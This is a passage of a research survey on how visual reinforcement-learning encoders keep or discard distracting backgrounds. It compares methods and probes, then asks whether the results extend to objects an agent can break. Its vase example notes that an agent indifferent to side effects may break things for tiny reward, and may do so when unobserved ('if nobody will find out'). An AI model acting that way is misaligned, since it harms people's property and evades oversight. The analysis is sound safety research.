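Encoding Reacher's two joint angles, two velocities and two target coordinates would take 60 bits at a generous 10 bits each. Freed and colleagues trained with four background videos. If each had 100 frames, identifying the current frame would take fewer than 9 bits. The latent state can therefore hold both the task variables and the identity of the frame, so limited capacity alone can't make the encoder discard the background.

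Because the length is fixed, a larger background signal still leaves less room for the task signal. If the background takes up half of the squared length, the noise grows by about 41% relative to the task signal, which makes rewards harder to predict. If it takes up 1%, the relative noise grows by only 0.5%, yet the background signal is still ten times the noise. This bottleneck therefore discourages a large background signal much more than a small, readable one.

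### What the VIBES experiments isolate

Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on the Distracting Control Suite with moving backgrounds, changing colours and a moving camera all at once. They used the easy setting and evaluated the agents on four videos not used in training. The table gives average returns over five runs after 500,000 environment steps. HRSSM is the hybrid world model trained on masked video.

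| Agent | Mean | Ball in Cup | Cartpole | Cheetah | Finger | Reacher | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 844 | 696 | 489 | 670 | 930 | 574 |
| VIBES without adversary | 606 | 593 | 658 | 436 | 469 | 925 | 556 |
| VIBES with reconstruction | 417 | 144 | 543 | 469 | 347 | 360 | 639 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 591 | 651 | 454 | 688 | 598 | 611 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 103 | 339 | 309 | 33 | 332 | 547 |
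| Deep bisimulation | 68 | 99 | 119 | 62 | 10 | 89 | 29 |

VIBES had the highest mean, and its lead over HRSSM was statistically significant (p = 0.022). Most of that lead came from Reacher, the only task on which the two differed significantly. Freed and colleagues suggest that other methods ignore Reacher's target because actions don't affect it. VIBES must encode the target to predict the reward.

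The two altered versions of VIBES both predict rewards and latent states, and they have the same bottleneck. The main difference is that only one also has to reconstruct the image, which lowered the mean from 606 to 417. The bottleneck therefore doesn't protect an agent whose objective favors encoding the background. On Walker, however, the version with reconstruction did slightly better than either version without it, so the effect of reconstruction depends on the task.

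Adding the adversary raised the mean score from 606 to 701, probably by preserving useful information rather than by removing more distractors. Suppose the encoder stores a random background frame. The dynamics model can't predict that frame, and without the adversary this failure lowers the objective. A perfect adversary fails equally and the two terms cancel, so storing the frame doesn't lower the objective. The full method therefore puts less pressure on the encoder to discard unpredictable distractors than the version without the adversary.

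Freed and colleagues expect the adversary to matter most when an image doesn't fully reveal the robot's state. If the state is fully visible and changes deterministically, the adversary's term is a constant. The adversary predicted better than the dynamics model throughout training on Cheetah Run, although its advantage shrank about fifteenfold.

None of these versions changes the noise or the size of the latent state, so the experiments don't test how much of the robustness comes from the bottleneck. DreamerV3 also did worse than VIBES with reconstruction, 277 to 417, but the two agents differ in latent state and memory as well as bottleneck. Separate measurements of nearest neighbours suggest that the background has little effect on VIBES's latent distances.

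The reward term largely explains what VIBES keeps. Without it, a constant latent state would be optimal, since the dynamics model and the adversary would predict it equally well. The encoder drops information because features compete for space in the latent state and there is no decoder, not because of the reward term.

### Data augmentation

Data augmentation can remove a distractor without using reward. The designer alters an image in a way that shouldn't matter and trains the encoder to give the original and altered images matching latent states. In the two-number example, changing the background from x to an unrelated x′ gives a matching loss that averages 2v². This loss keeps shrinking v even after the reward predictor's weight on the background has reached 0.

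*Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of alteration matters. Its method, T2RD, divides the latent state into content and style and gives only the content to a SAC agent. It trains the content to match across altered images and to predict the next content. A further loss requires the altered image's content, combined with the original's style, to reproduce the original's encoding.

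The agents were trained on images with plain backgrounds, altered in one or both of two ways. Random convolution passes the image through a filter with random weights, which changes the image's colours and textures. Random overlay blends in a photograph of another scene. The researchers then tested the agents with changed colours and with the video_easy and video_hard backgrounds.

| Task and augmentation | Changed colours | video_easy | video_hard |
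|---|---|---|---|
| Finger Spin, convolution | 973 | 605 | 227 |
| Finger Spin, overlay | 882 | 866 | 464 |
| Finger Spin, both | 984 | 966 | 833 |
| Cartpole Swingup, convolution | 854 | 589 | 213 |
| Cartpole Swingup, overlay | 751 | 749 | 519 |
| Cartpole Swingup, both | 857 | 847 | 725 |

Agents trained with convolution handled changed colours better, while those trained with overlay handled video better. Two other methods, SODA and SVEA, showed the same pattern on most tasks. The reward was the same in every version of a task, so it can't explain these differences. It also couldn't have taught the agents to ignore video, because the original training images contained none.

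The designer's judgment of what is irrelevant therefore replaces a reward signal, and that judgment can be wrong. Wang, Lin and their co-authors warn that their method might discard ground texture even when an agent needs it to navigate.

### TaskSense and its attention mask

An attention mask instead filters the image before it reaches the encoder. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) added such a mask to DreamerV3. A small network uses the previous latent state to assign an attention value between 0 and 1 to each cell of an 8-by-8 grid. The agent multiplies the pixels by these values and reconstructs only the masked image.

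A sparsity penalty on the average attention value pushes the mask toward closing. Reconstruction may add to this pressure, since a dark region is easy to reconstruct. Islam and Huber add an inverse-dynamics loss, which doesn't use reward, to keep useful regions open.

On Cheetah Run, the mask concentrated on the animal's legs. When the researchers removed inverse dynamics, attention spread across the image and returns fell substantially. Reward still trained the world model and could influence the mask indirectly, but it didn't keep attention on the legs by itself. Replacing the randomly sampled mask with a deterministic one also caused a large drop in returns.

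Over six tasks and five runs, TaskSense averaged 490 with distracting backgrounds, compared with 397 for DreamerV3. The background was a random video frame at every step, with no changes to colours or camera, so these scores aren't comparable with those of VIBES. On plain backgrounds, TaskSense averaged 708, compared with 777 for DreamerV3. The largest gap was on Walker Run, where TaskSense scored 474 and DreamerV3 scored 724. The mask may therefore hide useful details when there is nothing to filter out.

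Islam and Huber acknowledge that their method assumes the features that predict actions are the ones that matter for the task. They didn't test it on Reacher, where the target would show the difference between the two. A low attention value also only dims a region, and the encoder receives the mask along with the dimmed image, so it could in principle undo some of the dimming.

### Contrastive world models

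Contrastive world models provide a cleaner comparison. Besides Dreamer and the self-prediction agent that failed on natural video, Li trained a third agent with the same reward loss, transition loss and policy-learning method. This agent combines its latent state with the actions that follow and learns to pick out patches of the resulting future image from patches of other images in the batch.

With colour video behind the robot, only this contrastive agent made substantial progress, and it did so on all three tasks. The exact size of its advantage is uncertain because there were few runs. But the two agents that failed were trained with the reward loss, so that loss wasn't enough to make them robust.

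The contrastive agent's success doesn't show that it discarded the video. The objective could favour encoding the video, because patches of background can help identify the correct future image, especially if the other images come from different clips. Another plausible explanation for the success is that the objective made the latent state keep more information about the robot, which the policy could use despite the background. Li measured returns but didn't probe the latent states for information about the video or the robot.

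### Pretrained visual features

Training on other images can also make a representation robust before the agent earns any reward. *GIRL* (Hiremath, 2026) adds features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, to a world model based on DreamerV3. The features help predict the next latent state, and another loss keeps the latent states consistent with them. DINOv2 is frozen during training, so the agent's reward can't affect what it extracts from an image.

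Hiremath tested three robots in front of still frames from natural videos, with a new frame for each episode and ten runs per task. Scores are on a scale where random behaviour earns 0 and expert behaviour earns 1, averaged over the middle half of the results:

| Version | Score with distractors |
|---|---|
| GIRL | 0.76 |
| GIRL without DINOv2 features | 0.65 |
| GIRL with an equally large encoder trained on the task | 0.63 |
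| DreamerV3 | 0.54 |

The equally large encoder, which learned by reconstructing the agent's own images, scored lower. This suggests that the benefit of DINOv2 comes from its pretraining rather than its size. These figures need independent confirmation because the paper still contains placeholder values in its account of another experiment.

Hiremath attributes the result to DINOv2 features that change little with the background. In JEPA-Bisim, however, the main direction of variation in the DINOv2 features reflected the background. The studies may disagree because GIRL used a summary of the whole image, while JEPA-Bisim used features of separate patches.

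GIRL also keeps Dreamer's decoder, so its latent state must still encode the background to reconstruct the image. The pretrained features probably improve its returns by making imagined sequences more accurate rather than by removing background information.

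## Measuring what an encoder keeps

Researchers have judged most of these methods by return, which is the weakest of four kinds of evidence about what an encoder keeps. Plots of the latent space and decoded images are somewhat stronger, and measured distances between latent states are stronger still. A probe trained to recover the distractor gives the most direct evidence, but few studies have used one.

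### What returns can establish

A high return on a task with a video playing in the background doesn't show whether the encoder discards the video or keeps it and the policy ignores it.

Testing on new background videos at least rules out memorisation. When Stone and colleagues trained agents with more background videos, returns on those videos fell, while returns on unseen videos rose and then levelled off. An agent trained on only a few videos can apparently learn responses that work only for those videos. But good returns on unseen videos don't show that the encoder discards the background, because the policy could also learn to ignore unfamiliar background details that the encoder still represents.

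Luo and colleagues compared returns on a much larger scale than earlier studies. Their 370 task configurations consist of:

- 200 in which the agent receives numerical measurements plus random numbers (20 tasks, each with 10 kinds of noise),
- 30 in which a fixed matrix mixes the measurements and the random numbers together (6 tasks, 5 noise levels),
- 84 with images, tested on the same kind of background as in training (14 tasks, 6 backgrounds), and
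- 56 with images, tested on unseen backgrounds (14 tasks, 4 backgrounds).

They tested SAC, DeepMDP and five methods that train latent distances. These were deep bisimulation for control (DBC), the version of DBC that limits the length of latent states, MICo, RAP and SimSR. Each method had 12 runs per configuration with numerical inputs and 5 with images, and each run lasted about two million steps. Averaging the per-task returns over the 14 image tasks gives:

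| Method | Plain | Greyscale video | Colour video | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 675 | 654 | 645 | 497 |
| DeepMDP | 699 | 661 | 560 | 529 |
| DBC | 513 | 288 | 259 | 384 |
| DBC, limited length | 692 | 481 | 470 | 465 |
| MICo | 707 | 709 | 695 | 526 |
| RAP | 801 | 726 | 618 | 618 |
| SimSR | 675 | 649 | 615 | 564 |

SAC has no loss designed to filter out distractors, yet greyscale video lowered its average by only 3%. DeepMDP's average fell by 5%. Luo and colleagues conclude that this widely used test is not much harder than a plain background, at least for these two agents. DBC was the weakest method in every column.

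The averages hide large differences between tasks. Greyscale video lowered SAC's return from 577 to 360 on Cheetah Run and from 606 to 314 on Reacher Easy. These losses barely show in the average because the return on Point Mass, where the agent moves a small ball to a target, rose from 327 to 884. That rise is probably due to chance, since results on the plain version of the task varied greatly between runs. Without Point Mass, greyscale video would lower SAC's average from 702 to 636.

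Pixel noise, which gives every background pixel a new random value at each step, was the hardest setting overall. In Point Mass, the background covers 99.7% of the image, leaving about 20 pixels for everything else. With noise, five of the seven methods scored below 6 on this task. They probably failed to detect the ball, so a low return isn't evidence that an encoder wasted space on the background.

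DBC did better with noise backgrounds than with video backgrounds. This fits its loss, which pushes unpredictable backgrounds out of the latent state but barely penalises predictable ones. But the version with limited length shows no such difference, and with five runs per task, the results could be due to chance.

RAP achieved its lead with its distance loss nearly switched off, and that lead depends heavily on one task. On Reacher Easy with greyscale video, RAP scored 972 and the next best method scored 314. Without that task, MICo's average with greyscale video would be higher than RAP's, 747 to 707.

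### Normalisation and self-prediction

SimSR did best with numerical inputs, and extra noise hardly affected it. On Cheetah Run with 32 random numbers added to the observation, raising their standard deviation from 0.2 to 8 changed SimSR's return from 859 to 866, while SAC's fell from 674 to 579.

An encoder can ignore random numbers that arrive separately from the measurements by giving them zero weight. When a matrix mixes the two, the encoder has to learn to undo the mixing. In this setting, every method's performance dropped sharply as the noise grew, though less so for DeepMDP and SimSR.

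Luo and colleagues then looked for the source of SimSR's advantage. Besides relying heavily on self-prediction, SimSR normalises its latent states, so the researchers added layer normalisation to the other methods. This operation shifts and scales the numbers in each latent state to a common mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. With 32 random numbers of standard deviation 8, the average returns over six tasks were:

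| Method | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 |

Adding layer normalisation more than doubled DeepMDP's average and raised it to SimSR's level. DeepMDP has no distance loss, so self-prediction and normalisation can account for most of SimSR's advantage on these tasks. The image encoders in the main comparison all had layer normalisation already, and removing it substantially lowered every method's returns.

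Older comparisons are hard to interpret if the new method added a distance loss, a self-prediction loss and normalisation at once. A higher return doesn't show which of them helped, or whether any of them removed the distractor from the representation.

### Plots and decoded images

Researchers can examine the representation directly, rather than the policy's behaviour, by plotting the latent space. Freed and colleagues, who developed VIBES, recorded ten trajectories in Reacher Easy and rendered each one in front of ten videos. They encoded the images and used UMAP, a technique similar to t-SNE, to plot the latent states as points on a plane. The points moved clearly when the trajectory changed but barely when the video did.

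This is good evidence that the arm and the target shape the latent space more than the video does. But UMAP reduces 50 numbers to two, which could easily hide a faint trace of the video. Luo and colleagues add that such plots in earlier papers may not be statistically significant, because they show only a few examples.

Another approach is to pick an image and look at the images with the most similar latent states. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* does this for a small agent in a maze with a photographic background. An encoder trained by reconstruction grouped images with similar backgrounds and largely ignored the agent. An encoder trained to predict actions over several steps was also affected by the background. In theory, predicting actions doesn't require information about a background that is independent of them, so this result suggests that training may not find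 the representation the theory describes.

Decoded images are stronger evidence of what an encoder keeps when the background is present than when it is absent. Hutson and colleagues found that DreamerV3 accurately redrew a distracting background but not the cheetah in front of it, so the latent state must have contained enough information to draw that background. The missing cheetah is less conclusive, since omitting a small object adds little to the reconstruction error, and a decoder can leave it out even if the latent state contains some information about it. A missing background likewise doesn't show that the encoder dropped it, especially when a mask means the decoder doesn't have to draw it.

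### The denoising factor

Luo and colleagues replaced visual impressions with a number, the denoising factor. They take an observation that the agent encounters and measure two average distances in latent space:

- Pos is the average distance to observations with the same task state but a randomly drawn distractor.
- Neg is the average distance to other observations drawn at random from the agent's experience.

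The denoising factor is

DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos).

The factor lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 if changing only the distractor doesn't move the latent state at all, and 0 if that change moves the latent state as far as switching to a random observation does. The experiments used 16 observations of each type for every starting observation.

The factor can be high even when the latent state fully identifies the distractor. Suppose the latent state has two numbers. The first is 1 or −1, depending on the robot's position, and the second is 0.01 or −0.01, depending on which of two backgrounds is on the screen. All four combinations are equally common.

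To calculate Pos, keep the position and draw a new background. Half the time the background stays the same and the distance is 0, and half the time it changes and the distance is 0.02, so Pos is 0.01. For two random observations, the distance is 0, 0.02, 2 or very slightly more than 2, each with equal probability. Neg is therefore about 1.005, and

DF = (1.005 − 0.01) / (1.005 + 0.01) ≈ 0.98.

Yet the sign of the second number always reveals the background. If the encoder multiplied that number by 100, the latent state would contain the same information, but the denoising factor would fall to 0.26. The factor thus depends on how strongly the latent state expresses the background, while the amount of information also depends on how reliably it does so.

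The size of a signal still matters in practice, because a policy whose output changes smoothly with the latent state will react much less to a difference of 0.02 than to a difference of 2.

For a noiseless encoder, a factor of exactly 1 would mean that the distractor has no effect on the latent state in the situations the policy encounters. It wouldn't show that the encoder had kept everything the task needs. For example, an encoder that recorded only whether a robot was upright could reach 1 while losing the speed of the robot's legs.

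The factor also depends on the policy. If the robot in the example spends 99% of its time on one side, random pairs of observations usually share a position, and the factor falls from 0.98 to about 0.66 with the same encoder. Luo and colleagues warn that a policy can also inflate the factor by often revisiting similar states under different noise. This could happen if the encoder is trained more on ignoring noise in those states. Comparing denoising factors between agents with different policies can therefore be misleading.

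### Training an encoder with the distance loss alone

Luo and colleagues compared the losses on equal terms by separating the encoder under test from the agent that acts. A SAC agent with its own encoder collected all the data. A second encoder learned from those data using only the loss under test and did not influence the agent's actions. If a distance loss required a model of the next latent state, they trained that model without letting its error change the second encoder.

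This experiment used the six numerical tasks. The distance losses alone removed some noise, but self-prediction alone achieved higher denoising factors. Adding a distance loss to self-prediction generally brought no further improvement. Layer normalisation raised the factor substantially for self-prediction but only modestly for the distance losses. Multiplying every latent state by the same number leaves the factor unchanged, so scale alone doesn't explain this gain.

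MICo's factor remained low, as expected from a loss that can keep two observations with the same task state apart.

Self-prediction doesn't use reward, and adding reward prediction improved the factor only slightly, so most of the pressure to ignore distractors in this experiment came from self-prediction. Reward still had an indirect influence, because the SAC agent that collected the data learned from it. The distractors were unpredictable random numbers, so these results may not apply to smoothly moving video.

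### Unseen backgrounds

Luo and colleagues also tested agents on backgrounds that hadn't appeared in training. In the video settings, each agent trained with four or five driving clips and was tested with different ones. In the still-image settings, a single picture stayed behind the robot throughout training, and a different picture replaced it for the test.

All seven methods performed poorly when the background was a new still picture, in greyscale or colour. When every training image has the same background, the background adds the same amount to every latent state and causes no errors. The encoder can therefore do well without learning to ignore it, and a new picture may change the latent state in ways that did not occur in training.

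The agents generalised better to new videos. Even SAC lost little return when the greyscale clips changed, which led the researchers to question whether that setting requires a distance loss. Switching to unseen clips reduced return much more with colour video. SAC and DeepMDP remained competitive in these tests too.

### Which images are neighbours

Freed and colleagues measured the influence of the background on VIBES and DreamerV3 in Realistic ManiSkill, where a robot arm works in front of one of 88 indoor scenes. They trained each agent six times per task. Average returns, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

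| Agent | Learned parameters | Lift Cube | Turn Faucet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, large | 10.5 million | 607 ± 10 | 851 ± 70 |
| VIBES | 3.3 million | 562 ± 69 | 757 ± 76 |
| VIBES without adversary | 1.4 million | 509 ± 81 | 365 ± 261 |
| DreamerV3, small | 0.7 million | 435 ± 87 | 105 ± 27 |

The large DreamerV3 had a higher average than VIBES on both tasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.25 for Lift Cube and 0.11 for Turn Faucet). As Freed and colleagues point out, such a result doesn't establish that two agents are equally good. DreamerV3 also had 203,000 interactions with the environment, compared with 100,000 for VIBES, though all the agents received about 100,000 training updates.

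The large DreamerV3 reached a return of 851 on Turn Faucet, whereas Sun and colleagues had reported 138 for DreamerV3 and 278 for their hybrid world model. Model size and training set-up can evidently matter more on this task than a special method for handling distractors.

The researchers encoded 50 episodes, or 5,000 images, from each trained agent and rescaled each number in the latent states by how much it varied. For each image, they then found the five nearest latent states from other episodes and counted how many came from the same indoor scene.

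| | VIBES | DreamerV3, large | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift Cube | 8.0% ± 3.3 | 40.9% ± 7.1 | 1.1% |
| Turn Faucet | 5.6% ± 2.4 | 41.0% ± 7.1 | 1.1% |

DreamerV3's figures are more striking than they look because they are close to the highest one could expect. With 50 episodes and 88 scenes, many scenes appear only once, and images from those episodes can't have a neighbour with the same scene. If the environment draws scenes independently and with equal probability, the chance that none of the other 49 episodes uses a given image's scene is (87/88)⁴⁹, or about 57%. The highest share one could expect is therefore about 43%. Since DreamerV3 came close to this, an image with the same scene was usually among the nearest neighbours when one was available.

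DreamerV3 nevertheless earned high returns, so an agent can succeed while its latent state is organised mainly by background. This is less surprising with still scenes than with video, because identifying one of 88 scenes takes only about 6.5 bits and the agents were trained and tested on the same 88. DreamerV3 often did badly in the tests with moving video.

VIBES depended much less on the background, but its figures were still five to seven times the chance level of 1.1%. Even the lower ends of its confidence intervals, 4.7% and 3.2%, were above chance. Its latent states therefore probably retained some information about the scene. The neighbour test can't show how much, because two scenes could differ consistently in latent space without that difference determining which images are closest.

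The rescaling makes this test more sensitive to some faint signals than the denoising factor is. In the two-number example, it would give the background as much weight as the robot's position. But it would help much less if the encoder spread the background signal thinly across many numbers that also describe the robot.

Jha and colleagues' background test of CausalDreamer has a similar limitation, because it compares how large the changes are and doesn't show whether another network could identify the background.

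### Probing for the distractor

A probe tests whether a frozen encoder keeps information about a distractor. If the probe can identify the distractor from the encoder's output for new observations, that output must contain the information, however small the signal.

The probe's accuracy even sets a minimum on how much information there is. If K backgrounds are equally likely and the probe is wrong a fraction e of the time, a result known as Fano's inequality gives

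I ≥ log₂ K − H(e) − e log₂(K − 1),

where I is the information in the latent state about the background, in bits, and H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). In the StarWM study's toy world, a probe identified which of 20 background frames was present 82% of the time from DreamerV3's latent state. With K = 20 and e = 0.18, the latent state must have contained at least 2.9 of the 4.3 bits needed to identify the frame.

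A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. The probe may have been too simple or had too little training data, or the information may have been in a form it couldn't use. In the StarWM study, for example, the probe of the latent state did no better than guessing, but a more powerful probe might still find a trace of the frame there.

A successful probe can also mislead if the distractor is correlated with the task. For example, suppose every episode begins with the first frame of a clip and the cheetah always starts from a standstill. A probe could then estimate the frame number from the cheetah's speed, even if the encoder had dropped the video. Starting the clip at a random frame weakens this correlation. Researchers can also train a second probe to predict the background from the robot's true state, then check whether the probe trained on the latent state predicts it better.

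Few studies in this literature directly probe representations for the distractor. Besides the StarWM study, Liu and colleagues tested IFactor and found no detectable trace of an uncontrollable second cart and pole in the reward-relevant parts of its latent state. Both tests were small and used artificial scenes. Neither isolates the effect of training on reward when the background is natural video, because rewards in the StarWM toy world were random and IFactor learns partly by reconstruction.

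Most probes in this field look for information that the agent needs. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* tried to recover the true game state from the outputs of several frozen encoders, with coloured circles appearing at random positions in the background. In a game about catching fruit, an encoder trained to predict the agent's actions failed to represent the fruit accurately. This shows that an encoder can lose important information in a cluttered scene, but the paper didn't test whether the encoder had also discarded the circles. Likewise, Fu and colleagues checked task-informed abstraction by looking for reward information in the distractor model, not for background information in the task model.

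### Evidence from image classification

Researchers have done this kind of probing more systematically on networks that classify images. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to recognise one feature of an image while other features varied independently of the correct answer. In one set of images, for example, shapes were combined with textures, and the network had to identify either the shape or the texture and could ignore the other. The researchers then trained classifiers to read every feature from the networks' layers.

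The irrelevant features were harder to decode after training than in an untrained network, but decoding accuracy stayed above chance, so training had suppressed them without removing them. Among the layers tested, they were easiest to decode from the last convolutional layer and became harder to decode in the layers after it.

A network with random weights already preserves much of the information in an image, so a probe can detect an irrelevant feature even if training did nothing to favour it. A probe of an agent's encoder would therefore need to be compared with a probe of an untrained encoder to show whether training on reward had reduced the information about the background, increased it or left it unchanged.

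*An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024) found a similar pattern in networks that had to report the direction of a target among distracting shapes. The researchers tried to read the distracting shapes' direction, layout and position on the screen from each layer. These irrelevant features became harder to read in deeper layers but were only partly suppressed. The researchers had expected the suppression to be partial because the features all affected behaviour in the task.

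Both studies suggest that probing depth matters, since an agent's later layers could suppress a background that its latent state still contains. But the amount of suppression could be quite different in agents than in classifiers, because classifiers learn from fixed sets of labelled images, while an agent's encoder may also learn from self-prediction or reconstruction.

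## Whether the finding extends to other unrewarded features

Nearly all of these measurements concern things the agent can't change, such as a video or an indoor scene. The results would matter more for safety if they also applied to objects that an agent moves or breaks while doing something else. The argument for extending them has five steps:

1. Encoders in these tests lose much of the background.
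2. They lose it because it doesn't affect reward.
3. Encoders also lose unrewarded things that the agent itself changes.
4. This happens even in agents with many tasks or broad pretraining.
5. An agent whose latent state leaves out an object won't protect that object.

The evidence supports the first two steps only with qualifications. Latent states often vary little with the background, but traces of it can remain. Reward mainly determines what an encoder has to keep, while much of the removal comes from bottlenecks and other parts of training. The other three steps go beyond what the background tests measured.

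### A robot and three vases

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for carrying a box across a room with a vase in it, and receives no other reward or penalty. Whether a bisimulation representation includes the vase depends on where the vase stands and what happens if it breaks.

In the first case, the vase is on a small table beside the robot's path. The robot's elbow may knock the vase off, but the vase is too light to slow the robot down. Two states that differ only in whether this vase is intact lead to the same rewards under every action, so bisimulation groups them together. If the vase were heavy enough to stop the robot, the original bisimulation metric would keep the vase's position, because it considers every action, including driving into the table. The on-policy metric could ignore the position if the current policy never drove into the table.

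Now suppose the vase blocks the path. Without it, the delivery would take 10 steps. The robot can push through in 11 steps, breaking the vase, or go around in 12. With a discount factor of 0.99, pushing through is worth 0.895 and going around 0.886. The vase's position is now reward-relevant because it affects how long the delivery takes. But once the path is clear, bisimulation treats a broken vase the same as one that somebody moved aside intact.

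A robot that represents this vase perfectly, including how easily it breaks, will still push through it to gain 0.009 in reward. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) first made this point in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, using the example of a vase in a robot's path. They argue that an objective focused on one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to everything else, so an agent might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task. Their argument does not depend on the robot overlooking the vase.

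In the last case, the vase again blocks the path, but if the robot breaks it, someone switches the robot off before it can deliver the box. Pushing through now earns no reward, so the best policy is to go around. Even a 2% chance of being switched off would make the detour better. Bisimulation now has to keep the vase's fragility as well as its position, along with anything that affects whether the robot gets switched off, such as whether a person is in the room. If the room is empty and nobody will find out, pushing through is better again.

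### What a single reward preserves

Zhang and colleagues, who developed deep bisimulation for control, prove that if latent distances exactly equal bisimulation distances, the latent state encodes information about all the causal ancestors of the reward. A variable is a causal ancestor if a chain of causes leads from it to the reward. In their example, the reward depends on one variable, which in turn depends on another, so both are ancestors.

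The proof changes one variable at a time. Changing a variable that isn't an ancestor of the reward leaves present and future rewards the same whatever the agent does, so the bisimulation distance is 0. Changing an ancestor can alter the reward now or later, which makes the distance positive.

The vase beside the robot's path doesn't affect the reward, directly or indirectly, so an exact bisimulation representation drops it even though the robot can break it. A trained encoder may still keep it, because the loss in deep bisimulation for control barely penalises encoding differences that persist, such as whether the vase is broken.

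Zhang and colleagues conclude that the representation will also work for a new reward if the new reward's causal ancestors are among those of the old one. They expect a representation learned for walking to work for running, because both rewards depend on forward speed and whatever contributes to it. They don't expect it to work for picking up objects, because it would ignore the objects. This prediction directly supports extending the finding from backgrounds to objects the agent can change, but it follows from the theorem, not from an experiment.

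The experiment on changed rewards tested only features of the robot's body. Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder on Walker Walk, with coloured circles drifting in the background, and then froze it. They trained new SAC policies on its output for standing and running, with ten runs of each, and report that the results confirm their theorem. The walking reward already depends on how upright the torso is, its height and forward speed. The standing reward leaves out speed, and the running reward requires a higher speed. The test therefore shows that the encoder kept features the new tasks needed, but it doesn't show that the encoder dropped anything.

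Sharing causal ancestors with the original reward isn't always enough, either. Suppose a robot's reward is the total number of boxes on two shelves, and it can add a box to either shelf. Both shelves are causal ancestors of the reward, but a bisimulation representation only has to encode the total. If a new reward counts just the boxes on the left shelf, its causal ancestors are a subset of the original ones, but that count can't be recovered from the total.

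*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) directly tested the effect of reward on controllable features, though on a very small scale. The images were 12 by 12 pixels, and a patch in one corner showed a single bit in front of a predictable moving pattern. Versions of the environment differed in whether the agent's actions could change the bit and whether the reward depended on it. Pendharkar trained the same encoder three times with each of several objectives, then used a linear probe to check whether the encoder's output contained the bit.

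When the agent controlled the bit but earned nothing for it, the results were:

- An encoder trained by reconstruction kept the bit.
- An encoder trained with self-prediction and reward lost it, with a probe accuracy of about 51%, where guessing gives 50%.
- An encoder trained with self-prediction and inverse dynamics averaged 67%, but only because one run reached 100% while the other two stayed near chance.

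An encoder trained with reward can thus lose a feature that the agent itself changes. But reward doesn't seem to have caused the loss, because self-prediction without reward lost the bit too. Adding reward restored the bit only in the versions where the bit affected the reward.

An isolated bit is also easier to leave out of a representation than most physical objects. A real vase may slow the arm that hits it or leave pieces that make the floor slippery, and either effect can make the vase a causal ancestor of the reward.

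Training signals other than reward may preserve some of what the agent moves. *Sensorimotor World Models* trained an encoder without reward on images of coloured dots, using self-prediction and inverse dynamics. When the agent controlled two dots independently, the latent states varied in four main directions, one for each controllable coordinate. Adding a dot that moved randomly did not add a direction. When one command moved two dots together, there were only two main directions. A vase being pushed by an arm resembles the two dots that move together, because the arm's motion already reveals the action. Inverse dynamics might therefore preserve the arm but not the vase.

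### How more rewards enlarge the representation

An agent with several tasks has to keep whatever matters for any of them in its representation. Suppose a household robot moves between four rooms in a row. The rooms contain a lamp that is on or off, a vase that is intact or broken, and a picture that is straight or crooked, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 states. The robot can go left, go right, flip the lamp's switch or water a plant in the last room. As it moves, it may break the vase or knock the picture crooked.

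| Rewards | What bisimulation keeps | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Being at the charger in the first room | room | 4 |
| The same, plus keeping the lamp on | room, lamp | 8 |
| The same, plus watering the plant, using the vase to carry the water | room, lamp, vase | 16 |

No reward directly depends on the vase's condition, but the robot can't water the plant once the vase is broken. States can now share a group only if they match on all three rewards, so adding a reward can split groups but never merge them. The picture's condition is still irrelevant because the picture plays no part in any task. Having many tasks makes any given object more likely to matter for at least one of them, but doesn't guarantee it.

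*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much an optimal policy for a single reward reveals about its environment. If all environments with n states and m actions are equally likely beforehand, the policy reveals exactly n log₂ m bits. For the household robot, with 32 states and 4 actions, that is 64 bits. A full description of the environment would take 3,968 independent transition probabilities, so the policy contains only a very partial model of it.

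The assumption about environments matters because in an environment drawn at random in this way, every action has some chance of leading to every state, so no object is entirely irrelevant. The household robot's environment has much more structure. A policy for reaching the charger can ignore everything except the room. There are only 4⁴ = 256 such policies, so the policy reveals at most 8 bits.

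### General agents and their models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. Suppose the agent's chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

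|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices. For example, suppose a push topples the vase with probability P, and the robot can stand it up again. The robot can be given a goal with two ways to achieve it. It can turn left first and then have at most k out of m pushes topple the vase, or turn right first and then have more than k topple it. A competent agent will start with the turn that leads to the more likely outcome, so the value of k at which its choice switches gives an estimate of P. If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for n = 101 and 0.007 for n = 10,001.

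If this result applies, a general agent must have a model of how vases fall. But the goals in the theorem include toppling the vase and standing it up again, so an agent that achieves them would unsurprisingly know how the vase behaves. The theorem gives much less reason to expect such knowledge in an agent whose many goals never involve the vase.

The theorem also assumes that the environment is finite, that its rules don't change and that the agent observes it fully. Every state must be reachable from every other, so the theorem doesn't cover an environment where a vase can break and nobody can repair or replace it. The agent's goals must extend beyond the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for every goal about the next state without revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

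A small experiment with 20 states and 5 actions showed that the conditions on performance can be looser in practice. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the models recovered from those agents still had low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer sequences of goals.

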